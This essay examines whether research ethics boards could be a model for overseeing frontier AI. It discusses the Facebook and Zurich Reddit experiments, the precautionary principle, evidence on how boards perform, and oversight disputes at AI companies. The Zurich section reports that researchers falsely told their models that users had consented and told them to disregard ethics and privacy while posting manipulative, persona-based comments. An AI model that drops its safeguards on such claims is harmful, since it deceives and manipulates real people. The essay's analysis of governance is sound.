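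A new rule for AI would not have to copy this limit. The US government has already gone beyond it in biology. An executive order of May 2025 suspended "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ or toxin certain hazardous properties. According to *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, the definition requires that the results could have significant consequences for society, a criterion that earlier policies for institutions had not included. The National Institutes of Health then told the institutions it funds to identify and report such work themselves. So a government can require institutions to assess harm to society before an experiment, although self-reporting is a weak way to do it.

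### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who are not in direct contact. For a week, some users saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

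The effect was tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The researchers counted words and did not measure anyone's health, so the small average effect does not rule out that a few vulnerable users felt much worse.

Two of the authors were at Cornell University, but Cornell's research ethics board never judged the experiment because it decided that it did not need to. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces the university's statement, which says that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Jeffrey Hancock, the Cornell professor, saw only the results. The board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people. However, the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research, so the work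 may not have been divided as cleanly as the statement suggests.

The journal's editors did not know exactly what the board had decided. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, told Adrienne LaFrance of *The Atlantic* that the researchers' letter to her said they had Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". She gathered that Facebook had also reviewed the study "in some unspecified way". Retraction Watch, a website that follows problems in scientific publishing, later quoted the interview.

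Cornell's board could not have made Facebook ask its users for consent or let them opt out. Facebook was a private company with no obligation to follow the Common Rule, as the journal's editor-in-chief explained in July 2014 (Verma, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*). The researchers had counted users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Critics objected to this and to the lack of meaningful outside review, according to *Emotional Contagion* in Bit by Bit. The journal published its concern about the missing consent but did not retract the paper. Relias Media reports that Facebook later began developing its own review board.

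The case is poor evidence that research ethics boards don't fit the technology industry. Facebook's experiment had identifiable subjects and lasted a week, so a board would have known what to ask. It might have approved the experiment, because the Common Rule allows a board to waive consent for some low-risk studies. Researchers must then give the subjects more information afterwards where appropriate, which Facebook could have done by messaging its users the following week. New ethical principles would have helped Cornell's board far less than authority over Facebook.

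### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee but did not have to follow its advice. They wanted to test how well AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, AI models wrote 1,783 comments there over four months without the users' knowledge.

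The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Some responded only to the post. Others also drew on the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier messages. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. The personalized comments had the highest success rate, at 18%.

The forum's moderators listed some of the identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers checked each comment for harmful content. But they falsely told the model that users had given informed consent, and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy, as quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate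 Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of the *Washington Post*. The committee warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university described the committee's decisions as "not legally binding" (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). By the university's account, the committee wanted the team to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The team knowingly broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing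 so.

The moderators also said that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the committee. Under the Common Rule, researchers would have needed approval before making such a change.

After the moderators complained, the committee investigated and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication, but the university replied that the committee had no power to do so, that the risks were minimal and that the findings were important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews, in which its committee would coordinate with online communities before an experiment, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

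AI did not make this experiment especially hard for a committee to assess. In 1978 the American commission advised boards, in the Federal Register, to ask whether deception was likely to be harmful in itself and whether researchers could do without it. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method can't show how a real poster would respond, but a committee with a veto could have required something similar, or at least the moderators' permission.

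The critics are right about other parts of the case. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, said the experiment had damaged the forum, because people might no longer trust that they were arguing with humans. Most of the forum's readers took no part in the experiment. An American board could count this damage if it followed SACHRP's advice. But it would have to leave out the possibility of a propagandist using the results, which may be the most serious risk in a study of how to make machines persuasive.

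### Proposals for changing the boards

Researchers who have examined ethics boards' work on AI mostly want to adapt the boards rather than replace them. In *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues (2021) looked at boards in universities and companies, and recommended basing the need for review on a project's risk and uncertainty, whether or not it meets the legal definition of research. Under this test, a board would probably have looked at the program that underestimated Black patients' needs. Individual boards can't make this change, because regulations set their scope.

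Friesen and colleagues also want board members to have clear authority over approval and to make their decisions openly. Phoebe Friesen told Relias Media that this matters most for the new boards at technology companies, many of which are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". The Zurich committee had the same weakness, though it belonged to a university.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies data and AI, reached similar conclusions in a report based on a literature review, workshops and interviews. Kherroubi Garcia (2023), a co-author of the report, summarizes it in *Looking before we leap*. Many boards lack the money, training and expertise to review AI research. Their principles come from medicine and assume that researchers have fairly close contact with their subjects, whereas a team that works with millions of online records may never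 meet any of its subjects. Boards also struggle with harms that appear only as a project goes on, and company boards disclose too little about how they work.

The institute recommends that boards review high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect the data and again before they publish. It also recommends that researchers describe the likely effects on society, that boards include people with experience of those effects, and that funders pay for members' time, which boards have traditionally treated as voluntary work. These changes are sensible, but in the United States a description of social effects would have limited influence on a board's decision as long as the Common Rule excludes long-range effects from what boards count.

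Researchers and ethics committee members discussed the same problem at a University of Oxford workshop in March 2024. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants generally agreed that the existing system was a good basis for reviewing AI research. They wanted faster decisions, a panel of AI experts whom committees could consult, and periodic reviews in case a team changed its methods after approval. Some worried that committees would be too strict with harmless projects just because they used AI. The workshop was partly the ethics committee's own project, so the participants' approval of the existing system is not strong evidence. Boards are also getting more practical help, such as the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025).

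All this work is about research projects, many of them in health. It gives good reason to think that boards can learn to review a study that uses AI, but much less reason to think that they could review a frontier model.

### Reviewing decisions instead of studies

Defenders of prior approval can reply that a developer makes separate decisions about a frontier model, even if the model may change constantly. Licensing rules would require review of the main ones: starting a large training run, letting staff use the model, and releasing it. Each decision has a date and a person responsible, and the developer can describe its plans in a document. Reviewers can examine that document without a list of the people the model might harm.

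Changes between these decisions are harder to handle. Even if major changes needed fresh approval, a developer could make twenty small updates and end up with a very different model. Periodic reviews like those suggested at Oxford would help, because reviewers would compare the current model with the one they had approved. Medical boards already do something similar. The 1978 Federal Register report pointed out that early results may reduce the uncertainty that justified a trial, so boards should check that patients aren't still on a treatment that has turned out to be worse.

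Consent is a bigger problem for the comparison. A patient can read about the risks of a cancer drug and decide to take them. The commission therefore thought that when the subjects were normal adults, a board should mainly make sure they had enough information, unless the risk was extremely unreasonable. A developer can't get consent from everyone its model might harm. Reviewers would have to decide on the public's behalf how much risk to accept, which is a more political job than checking that subjects are informed.

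This is a good reason to give the job to a public agency instead of a committee modelled closely on a hospital's. It is not a reason to avoid requiring advance approval or making refusals binding. Drug regulators do both, and they too decide for people who took no part in the trials.

### The case against precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction, because almost every choice carries some risk. If people must show that something is safe before doing it, they may not regulate either, because regulation can also do harm. A government that closes nuclear power stations to avoid an accident may burn more coal instead. Slow drug approval prevents some poisonings, but other patients die waiting.

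Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind a loss more than a missed gain. For example, an AI model that finds security flaws could help criminals break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital repair the flaws first. Regulators will see either blocking or allowing the model's release as the cautious choice, depending on which use they mainly think about.

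A defender might answer that the strong principle places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and that a regulator who refuses a model is not proposing an activity. This answer avoids the contradiction only by ignoring the harm a refusal can do. Defenders do better to accept Sunstein's point and narrow the principle.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner draws on John Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must carry outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a disaster.

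Some decisions about frontier models could meet these conditions. Researchers have no settled way to estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system, and such a loss could be unacceptable. The condition about gains is more doubtful. Most people could wait for a slightly better chatbot, but some would not want to wait for a model that might find a cure for their disease. Waiting also may not guarantee much if a less careful developer releases a similar model in the meantime. So Gardiner's principle would justify caution about some models but not others.

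Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, requires precautions to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he asks people first to specify what kind of harm they want to prevent, how much evidence of it they need, and what they will do in response. The resulting rule must be consistent, meaning that it does not also forbid the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those that cost less and have fewer side effects.

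Suppose a regulator must block any step that could credibly cause an irreversible disaster. If releasing a new model could credibly cause one, the rule blocks the release. The same rule applies to a three-month delay. A delay would cost the developer money and might deprive some patients of help, but in most cases it would not credibly cause an irreversible disaster. The rule then allows the delay, which avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, where a precautionary rule forbids every option. If close monitoring would reduce the danger just as much, the regulator should choose that because it costs less.

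The result depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. If the rule blocked any step that might cost a single life, it could forbid both the release and the delay, and Sunstein's objection would apply again. The rule would also fail if the delay let a reckless rival build a more dangerous model first. Regulators would then have to look for another precaution, such as letting the careful developer use its model under tight restrictions.

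Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution. In the same book, he proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks when nobody can assign them probabilities, provided governments also consider the downsides of their precautions. His disagreement with Gardiner and Steel is therefore smaller than it appears, and none of the three would apply the strong principle to every new product.

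Research ethics boards don't apply it either, since they weigh a trial's risks against its benefits. But Sunstein's complaint about overlooked risks still applies to them. A patient injured by an approved trial can complain to the board, but one who dies because a useful trial started a year late will probably never know that the board had a role in the delay. As a result, only researchers who set out to measure the harm from delay can see it.

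## Whether research ethics boards prevent harm, and what they cost

Researchers have little evidence that research ethics boards protect anyone, and only somewhat better evidence of the burdens they impose. Even so, supporters of AI review boards tend to assume that research ethics boards protect patients, while critics tend to assume that they hold up useful research.

Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 studies of American research ethics boards for *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011). The studies measured things like who sat on the boards, how long reviews took, what changes the boards asked for and how much their decisions differed. None showed whether review reduced harm to research participants.

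A broader search a few years later, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), had much the same result. It covered 198 studies, mostly from North America and Europe, and none was a controlled trial of ethics review. About three-quarters looked at administrative processes, and only seven involved research participants. One British study followed up the projects that a committee had approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%, but these figures give little information about what happened to the patients.

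A controlled trial of whether ethics review prevents harm would be difficult. The law requires review of most medical research, so researchers could compare two kinds of review but could not leave a comparison group unreviewed. Serious avoidable harm also seems to be rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that it occurs in one approved study in 1,000 and that better review would halve this rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 studies under each kind of review to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only about 21,000 registered studies in the United States were recruiting volunteers in October 2022, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

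*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 20 review board panels at 10 large medical institutions reviewing 104 protocols. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But in half of the reviews they did not discuss how the risks compared with the benefits, which the Common Rule requires a board to judge before it approves a study. Members may have weighed them privately, but it's worrying that they so often discussed the consent form without discussing this central question.

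Boards' letters to researchers give some indirect evidence of benefit. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) cites a study of such letters, from which one can infer what harms the boards prevented. Most were fairly minor, and preventing them was a benefit only if the board was right to object, which the researchers might dispute.

### Studies that nobody proposes

The boards' main benefit may be deterrence. A researcher who knows that a board will read the plan may drop a dangerous idea or make it safer before submitting it. This benefit goes unrecorded because nobody keeps a list of the studies that researchers considered and abandoned.

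A board's refusal rate is weak evidence of whether it prevents harm. A board that refuses one study in 200 may be approving almost anything, or researchers may have learned not to submit unacceptable studies.

It is also hard to judge the boards by comparing the periods before and after review became compulsory. Studies as bad as those Henry Beecher described in 1966 seem rarer now, but medical attitudes have changed since then, journals ask about ethics approval, and patients know more about their rights. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the boards, but they probably deserve some of the credit, because anyone who wanted to repeat the Tuskegee study would have to describe it to a committee or lie.

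Ethics review can also do harm by deterring useful studies, since some researchers may expect months of argument and never propose them. A survey could ask researchers which ideas they had given up, but they would probably be more willing to mention a good idea than an unethical one.

In 2023, GAO suggested substitutes for a direct measure, such as giving boards mock protocols with known ethical problems or surveying participants about whether they feel protected. Mock protocols would at least show whether a board notices problems. HHS held meetings on the options, and GAO closed its recommendation even though the department had adopted no new measure.

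### Deaths in approved studies

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and medicine. The trial tested whether the treatment was safe, so he could not expect to benefit. Doctors infused him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later after a severe immune reaction.

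The university's board had approved the trial, and the FDA and the national committee on recombinant DNA had also examined it. The FDA later found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit when they treated him. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. The board might have caught that omission, but it could hardly have acted on side effects that nobody had reported to it.

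In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre, volunteered for a study there on how healthy lungs protect themselves against asthma attacks. Researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug that the FDA had not approved for inhalation. Her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June. Papers from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but the lead researcher had missed them and the ethics board had not asked for better evidence of safety. The researcher had also failed to promptly report that an earlier volunteer had developed a cough.

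On 19 July 2001, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins, roughly 2,400 studies. It found that the university's review board had approved most new studies without discussing each one at a full meeting. Patients could continue treatment if stopping would harm them. Within days, the office began to lift the suspension on condition that the university correct the problems and review its studies again. The suspension interrupted many studies unrelated to the one Roche had joined, but it quickly made the university take its board more seriously.

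Both deaths show how much a board depends on what researchers find out and choose to report. They don't prove that boards are useless, because nobody knows how many other deaths boards have prevented.

### A fake device and three real boards

GAO tested that dependence directly by inventing a medical device company, a researcher and a product. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that the investigators sent three independent boards a plan to test the product on women after surgery. Independent boards are outside the organizations whose research they review. The plan was deliberately vague about safety. The product, "Adhesiabloc", was based on a real one that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

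One of the three, a commercial board called Coast IRB, approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device, which Coast could have checked in the agency's online database. Coast mainly wanted a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

The other two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other for a diagram of the incisions. A member of one board called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the researcher's fake medical licence.

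GAO's investigators also invented a review board that used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent them its plan for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could legally have allowed the trial to begin at the new site. HHS registered the board and approved the fake device company's written promise to follow the rules. Three employees handled about 600 such applications a month, and HHS said they did not check whether the information was true.

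Medical Device Daily reported that Coast accused GAO of fraud and said no patient in a trial Coast had reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Coast also said that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it, though a board that doesn't check its applicants might not detect fraud. Koustas (2009) recounts in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and soon closed.

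One approval out of three isn't a reliable failure rate, especially since GAO picked boards that asked for relatively little paperwork at first. The two refusals show that an independent board can be thorough. But a real company could have ignored them and started its trial with Coast's approval, so if applicants can choose their reviewer, the most lenient board matters more than the average one.

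### The growth of commercial review

GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only about 2% of the boards it counted. The pandemic may have inflated the last part of this rise by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. Private equity firms bought and merged independent boards, and by 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed.

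The companies' main attraction is speed. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards tend to meet more often and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other work to do, so a faster review is not necessarily less careful. One expert GAO interviewed praised the training and resources of staff at boards with private equity owners.

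Most of the experts worried that an emphasis on profit or speed might lead for-profit review boards to pay less attention to possible harm. Some companies try to protect their reviewers by keeping sales staff out of meetings and barring members from owning shares. These rules remove a member's direct financial stake in an approval, but the company still needs customers.

Nobody knows whether commercial boards make worse decisions, and it is hard to find out because many won't let researchers observe them. Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* describes a study in which close to 82% of academic boards agreed to take part, compared with only 23% of commercial boards that act as the single reviewer for multi-site trials. Some of the boards that refused full participation cited confidentiality or a lack of time.

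University boards have conflicts of interest too. Their universities want research money, and members may have ties to the companies whose trials they review. In a 2015 survey of academic board members, cited by the US Government Accountability Office, 25% of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a related protocol, although the rules forbid this.

Federal agencies inspect few research ethics boards each year. From 2010 to 2021, OHRP averaged seven inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. The FDA averaged 133, or roughly 13% of organizations with boards. FDA inspectors found violations serious enough for official action in only 4% of their inspections. OHRP's inspections are more thorough, and in 52% of the routine ones, inspectors found that the board had broken a rule. Many of these violations may have been minor, but the difference suggests that more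 thorough inspections uncover more violations.

In 2024 the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the agency can manage. Staff cuts have slowed similar work at OHRP, according to GAO's December 2025 update.

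### Disagreement and delay

Boards often disagree about the same study. Green and colleagues sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They had designed the study to qualify for quicker review by a single board member. Ten boards used that procedure, 31 required a full meeting, one decided the study needed no review, and one rejected it as too risky.

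For one study that only observed ordinary care, ethics approval took from 52 to 798 days, depending on the site, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Most revisions concerned the wording of the consent form. The process probably gave patients little protection, since the study did not change their care.

Disagreement between boards doesn't always show that one of them made a mistake. Hunter gives the example of a five-country study whose researchers thought the New Zealand committee was overzealous. That committee might have been the only one to notice a real risk. But the 43 boards in Green's study worked in one health system under the same federal rule, so local differences probably don't explain decisions that ranged from exemption to refusal.

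*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* (2024) reports similar variation in a study at hospitals in several countries, many of them poor or middle-income. Of 62 sites with data, 47 required review by a full board. Boards were willing to waive consent at 82% of the sites that joined the study but only 47% of those that did not. This suggests that a board's rules may affect which hospitals take part, and therefore which patients the results describe. The sites may also have differed in other ways.

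Multi-site studies make the problem worse because each extra board can ask for something different. The Common Rule now requires a single board for most of them, which should reduce the duplication, but one board's mistake can then affect every site.

Nobody knows how large the burden is for other research. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* concluded that boards clearly impose one, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size. Researchers also cause some of the delay themselves. In New South Wales, Australia, in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 with the researchers, who were presumably making changes.

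### How many lives delay may cost

Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, tried in 2011 to work out how many people die because ethics rules delay useful research. Their main example was ISIS-2, a large trial in the 1980s of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase for heart attacks. Hunter reproduces their calculation:

19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

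The number of patients comes from American hospitals, which admitted about 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987. About 31% of such patients were suitable for the treatment, or 19,633 a month. Among them, the treatment would prevent between five and six deaths per 100 patients. Less than 1% of American heart specialists used it before the trial, and 76% of suitable patients received it by 1998, a rise of about 75 percentage points. (Multiplying the rounded figures gives nearly 6,600, so the published total presumably uses a more exact death rate.)

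The eight-month delay is the least certain part of the estimate. Britain enrolled 177 patients a month, the United States 12 and the other countries 322, so the trial needed over 33 months to reach about 17,200 patients. If the United States had matched Britain's rate, the trial would have needed only about 25 months. Whitney and Schneider, following an earlier argument by the trial's investigators, blamed the difference on American consent rules. British doctors could simply mention that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form.

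The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the assumed delay. The investigators' more cautious guess of six months gives about 4,900 deaths. If the United States had enrolled as many patients per head as Britain, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, which gives over 16,000. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* quotes a range of 3,600 to 10,000. No one can check these figures against a list of patients, because they compare what happened with a faster trial that never took place.

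The calculation also assumes that doctors would have adopted the treatment eight months earlier if the results had come eight months earlier. But an Italian trial, GISSI, had already reported in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives. Some doctors would have changed their practice because of that trial, regardless of when ISIS-2 finished.

Hunter's best objection is that most of this delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers should do even if no board requires it, rather than from board review. A shorter form might have been better for someone having a heart attack, but that concerns what consent requires and is little evidence of the harm done by having a committee.

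ISIS-2 was also unusually successful, because heart attacks are common and the treatment worked very well. Most trials save far fewer lives, and delaying a trial of a drug that turns out not to work may cause no deaths. Multiplying the ISIS-2 figure by the number of trials would therefore give a total that is far too high.

Hunter also argues that researchers do other work while they wait for approval, so they produce roughly the same amount of research. This is less convincing because, if every trial starts two months late, patients get each new treatment two months later, even if researchers finish as many trials each year.

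Delays from ethics review probably cause deaths, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many. An Astral Codex Ten review of Whitney's later book reports the claim that the stricter system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Both estimates are too confident, particularly the one for deaths prevented, since nobody can count the dangerous studies that researchers decided not to propose.

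SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen treatment for premature babies, shows how critics can fault the same board process for doing both too much and too little. The trial ran at 22 American sites from 2004 to 2009 and found that babies with lower oxygen levels were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness but more likely to die. Doctors changed their guidelines as a result. Whitney argues that regulation delayed the trial, and that in the meantime doctors knew less about how to save the babies in their care. Despite the delay, the lead university's board approved consent forms that omitted some foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death, according to a 2013 finding by the federal Office for Human Research Protections.

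### Using AI to help the boards

Some researchers think language models could make boards faster and more consistent. *Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the inconsistency to poor records. Many boards have no searchable archive of their past decisions, so members may not know how the board treated a similar study two years earlier.

One proposal is to train a model on a board's own decisions and let it look up current regulations and local policies. The model could check whether an application was complete and its documents were consistent, then point board members to similar cases. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision. In an early test cited in the proposal, four general-purpose models each found several ethical issues across seven case studies, but they also missed important ones.

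The simplest checks are probably the most promising. An AI system connected to the right databases could have shown Coast that the FDA had no record of clearing the device, and might have found the old papers on hexamethonium before Roche inhaled it. A tired volunteer may skip such tedious searches. The FDA is also exploring AI tools to help it inspect more boards.

Consistency is harder to achieve. A model trained on one board's decisions could help that board decide similar cases the same way, but it would also learn the board's mistakes. Models trained on two boards with different habits could disagree as much as the boards do. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that members might stop thinking carefully if they believed the model had already done the work. They call for pilot studies, which should measure whether members find more planted errors with the model's help, as well as whether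 they finish sooner.

### What a company could expect from a similar committee

A company that copied a research ethics board could reasonably expect its staff to write better plans, because they would have to explain the risks to someone outside the project. The reviewers would probably notice some missing evidence, as two of the three boards did with the fake device. Staff might also abandon a few bad ideas before anyone else saw them.

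The committee would be much less likely to catch something that staff left out. The researchers in the Gelsinger trial did not properly report earlier side effects, and an AI team could similarly leave out a worrying test result. Reviewers would need the original test records and time to read them. Otherwise they might spend most of their meetings improving the wording of documents, as many medical boards seem to do.

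A company could test its committee better than most hospitals test theirs. It could occasionally submit an invented project with a serious flaw, as GAO did, to see whether the members noticed the flaw. It could also keep early drafts of real proposals, which would show some of the changes staff made in anticipation of review. Even then, a developer that releases only a few major models a year would have too few cases to show that its committee had prevented a rare disaster.

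Developers that hired outside firms to review their work could probably get quick decisions from experienced people, but they would recreate the problem of the commercial boards, whose customers can take their business elsewhere. When a committee of either kind became careless, someone would have to notice and correct it. At Johns Hopkins, that happened only after a volunteer died, and it took a federal office with the power to stop the university's research.

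## What AI company committees have stopped and what they have not

A committee's power is hard to judge until its members object to something executives want. If everyone agrees that a project is a bad idea, the project ends whether or not the committee could have stopped it. Disputes between AI companies and their review committees rarely become public, and in most of the known ones, the company ignored the committee, bypassed it or shut it down.

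### Refusals that companies accepted

Committees at technology companies have turned projects down. Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud business had spent weeks discussing whether to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google refused because the system might repeat old biases about race and gender. It had also blocked new features that analysed people's emotions, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. Panels of executives or other senior staff made these decisions, which the companies' own ethics chiefs described to Reuters. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, said that the company had given up significant sales on the advice of its AI ethics committee, but he did not name the customers.

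None of these refusals kept a company's most important product off the market. They cost the companies some money, but Google could lose one lending client and still sell cloud services to thousands of others.

### Google's and Axon's outside advisers

Google abolished its best-known outside committee before the members had reviewed anything. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council had eight outside members, who would meet four times that year and could only give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying the council could not work as intended in the current environment and the company would find other ways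 to get outside opinions.

Google's council is weak evidence about whether outside advisers can restrain a company, because it never gave Google any advice to reject. Its end shows how easily a company can close a committee that no law or contract protects. Google's employees also had more influence over the company than the council did.

The ethics board at Axon, the Taser maker, lasted longer. It could only advise, but at first the company listened. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on Axon's police body cameras, and the company agreed not to sell it for the time being.

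In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. Smith said that he had meant to start a public discussion, and that he regretted that the members had left before the company could address their questions.

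The Axon board's vote did not stop the announcement, but the resignations seem to have stopped the project, at least for a while. They worked because the members were well-known outsiders whose departure embarrassed the company. Members can resign only once, though, and by the time Axon paused the project, it had lost most of its experienced reviewers.

### Microsoft's test in India

The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI had more formal power, since both companies needed its approval to release their most capable models. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported an accusation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said he had heard that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch after it found out.

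Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed to the newspaper that the test had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that an OpenAI director learned about the test from an employee, not from the chief executive, Sam Altman.

If this account is right, the board had no chance to reject the test before it began. A hospital that started a heart trial without approval could lose its federal funding. Microsoft faced no comparable penalty, and the public heard about the test only because a former employee talked to a reporter.

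### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

Few reviewers at an AI company have had as much formal power as OpenAI's nonprofit board had in November 2023. It controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

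OpenAI disputes the common account of Altman's dismissal as a fight over safety. A law firm that investigated for the company concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of products or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be partly true, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

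The directors could not enforce their decision because employees whose shares depended on the company's success could leave for Microsoft, and the board would then have had little left to control. Any committee whose refusal would badly hurt the staff faces this problem. It is less of a problem when the law requires the refusal, because employees who moved to a rival would face the same rule there.

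In December 2023 OpenAI announced an advisory group that would send its recommendations to executives and directors at the same time. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a summary of a news report, the directors could reverse the executives' decisions on risky models, but it was unclear whether they would.

### Automated reviews at Meta

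A company can also weaken review without overruling anyone. At Meta, human reviewers used to check new features for risks, including those to privacy and young people, and a product team generally needed their approval before launch. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met them.

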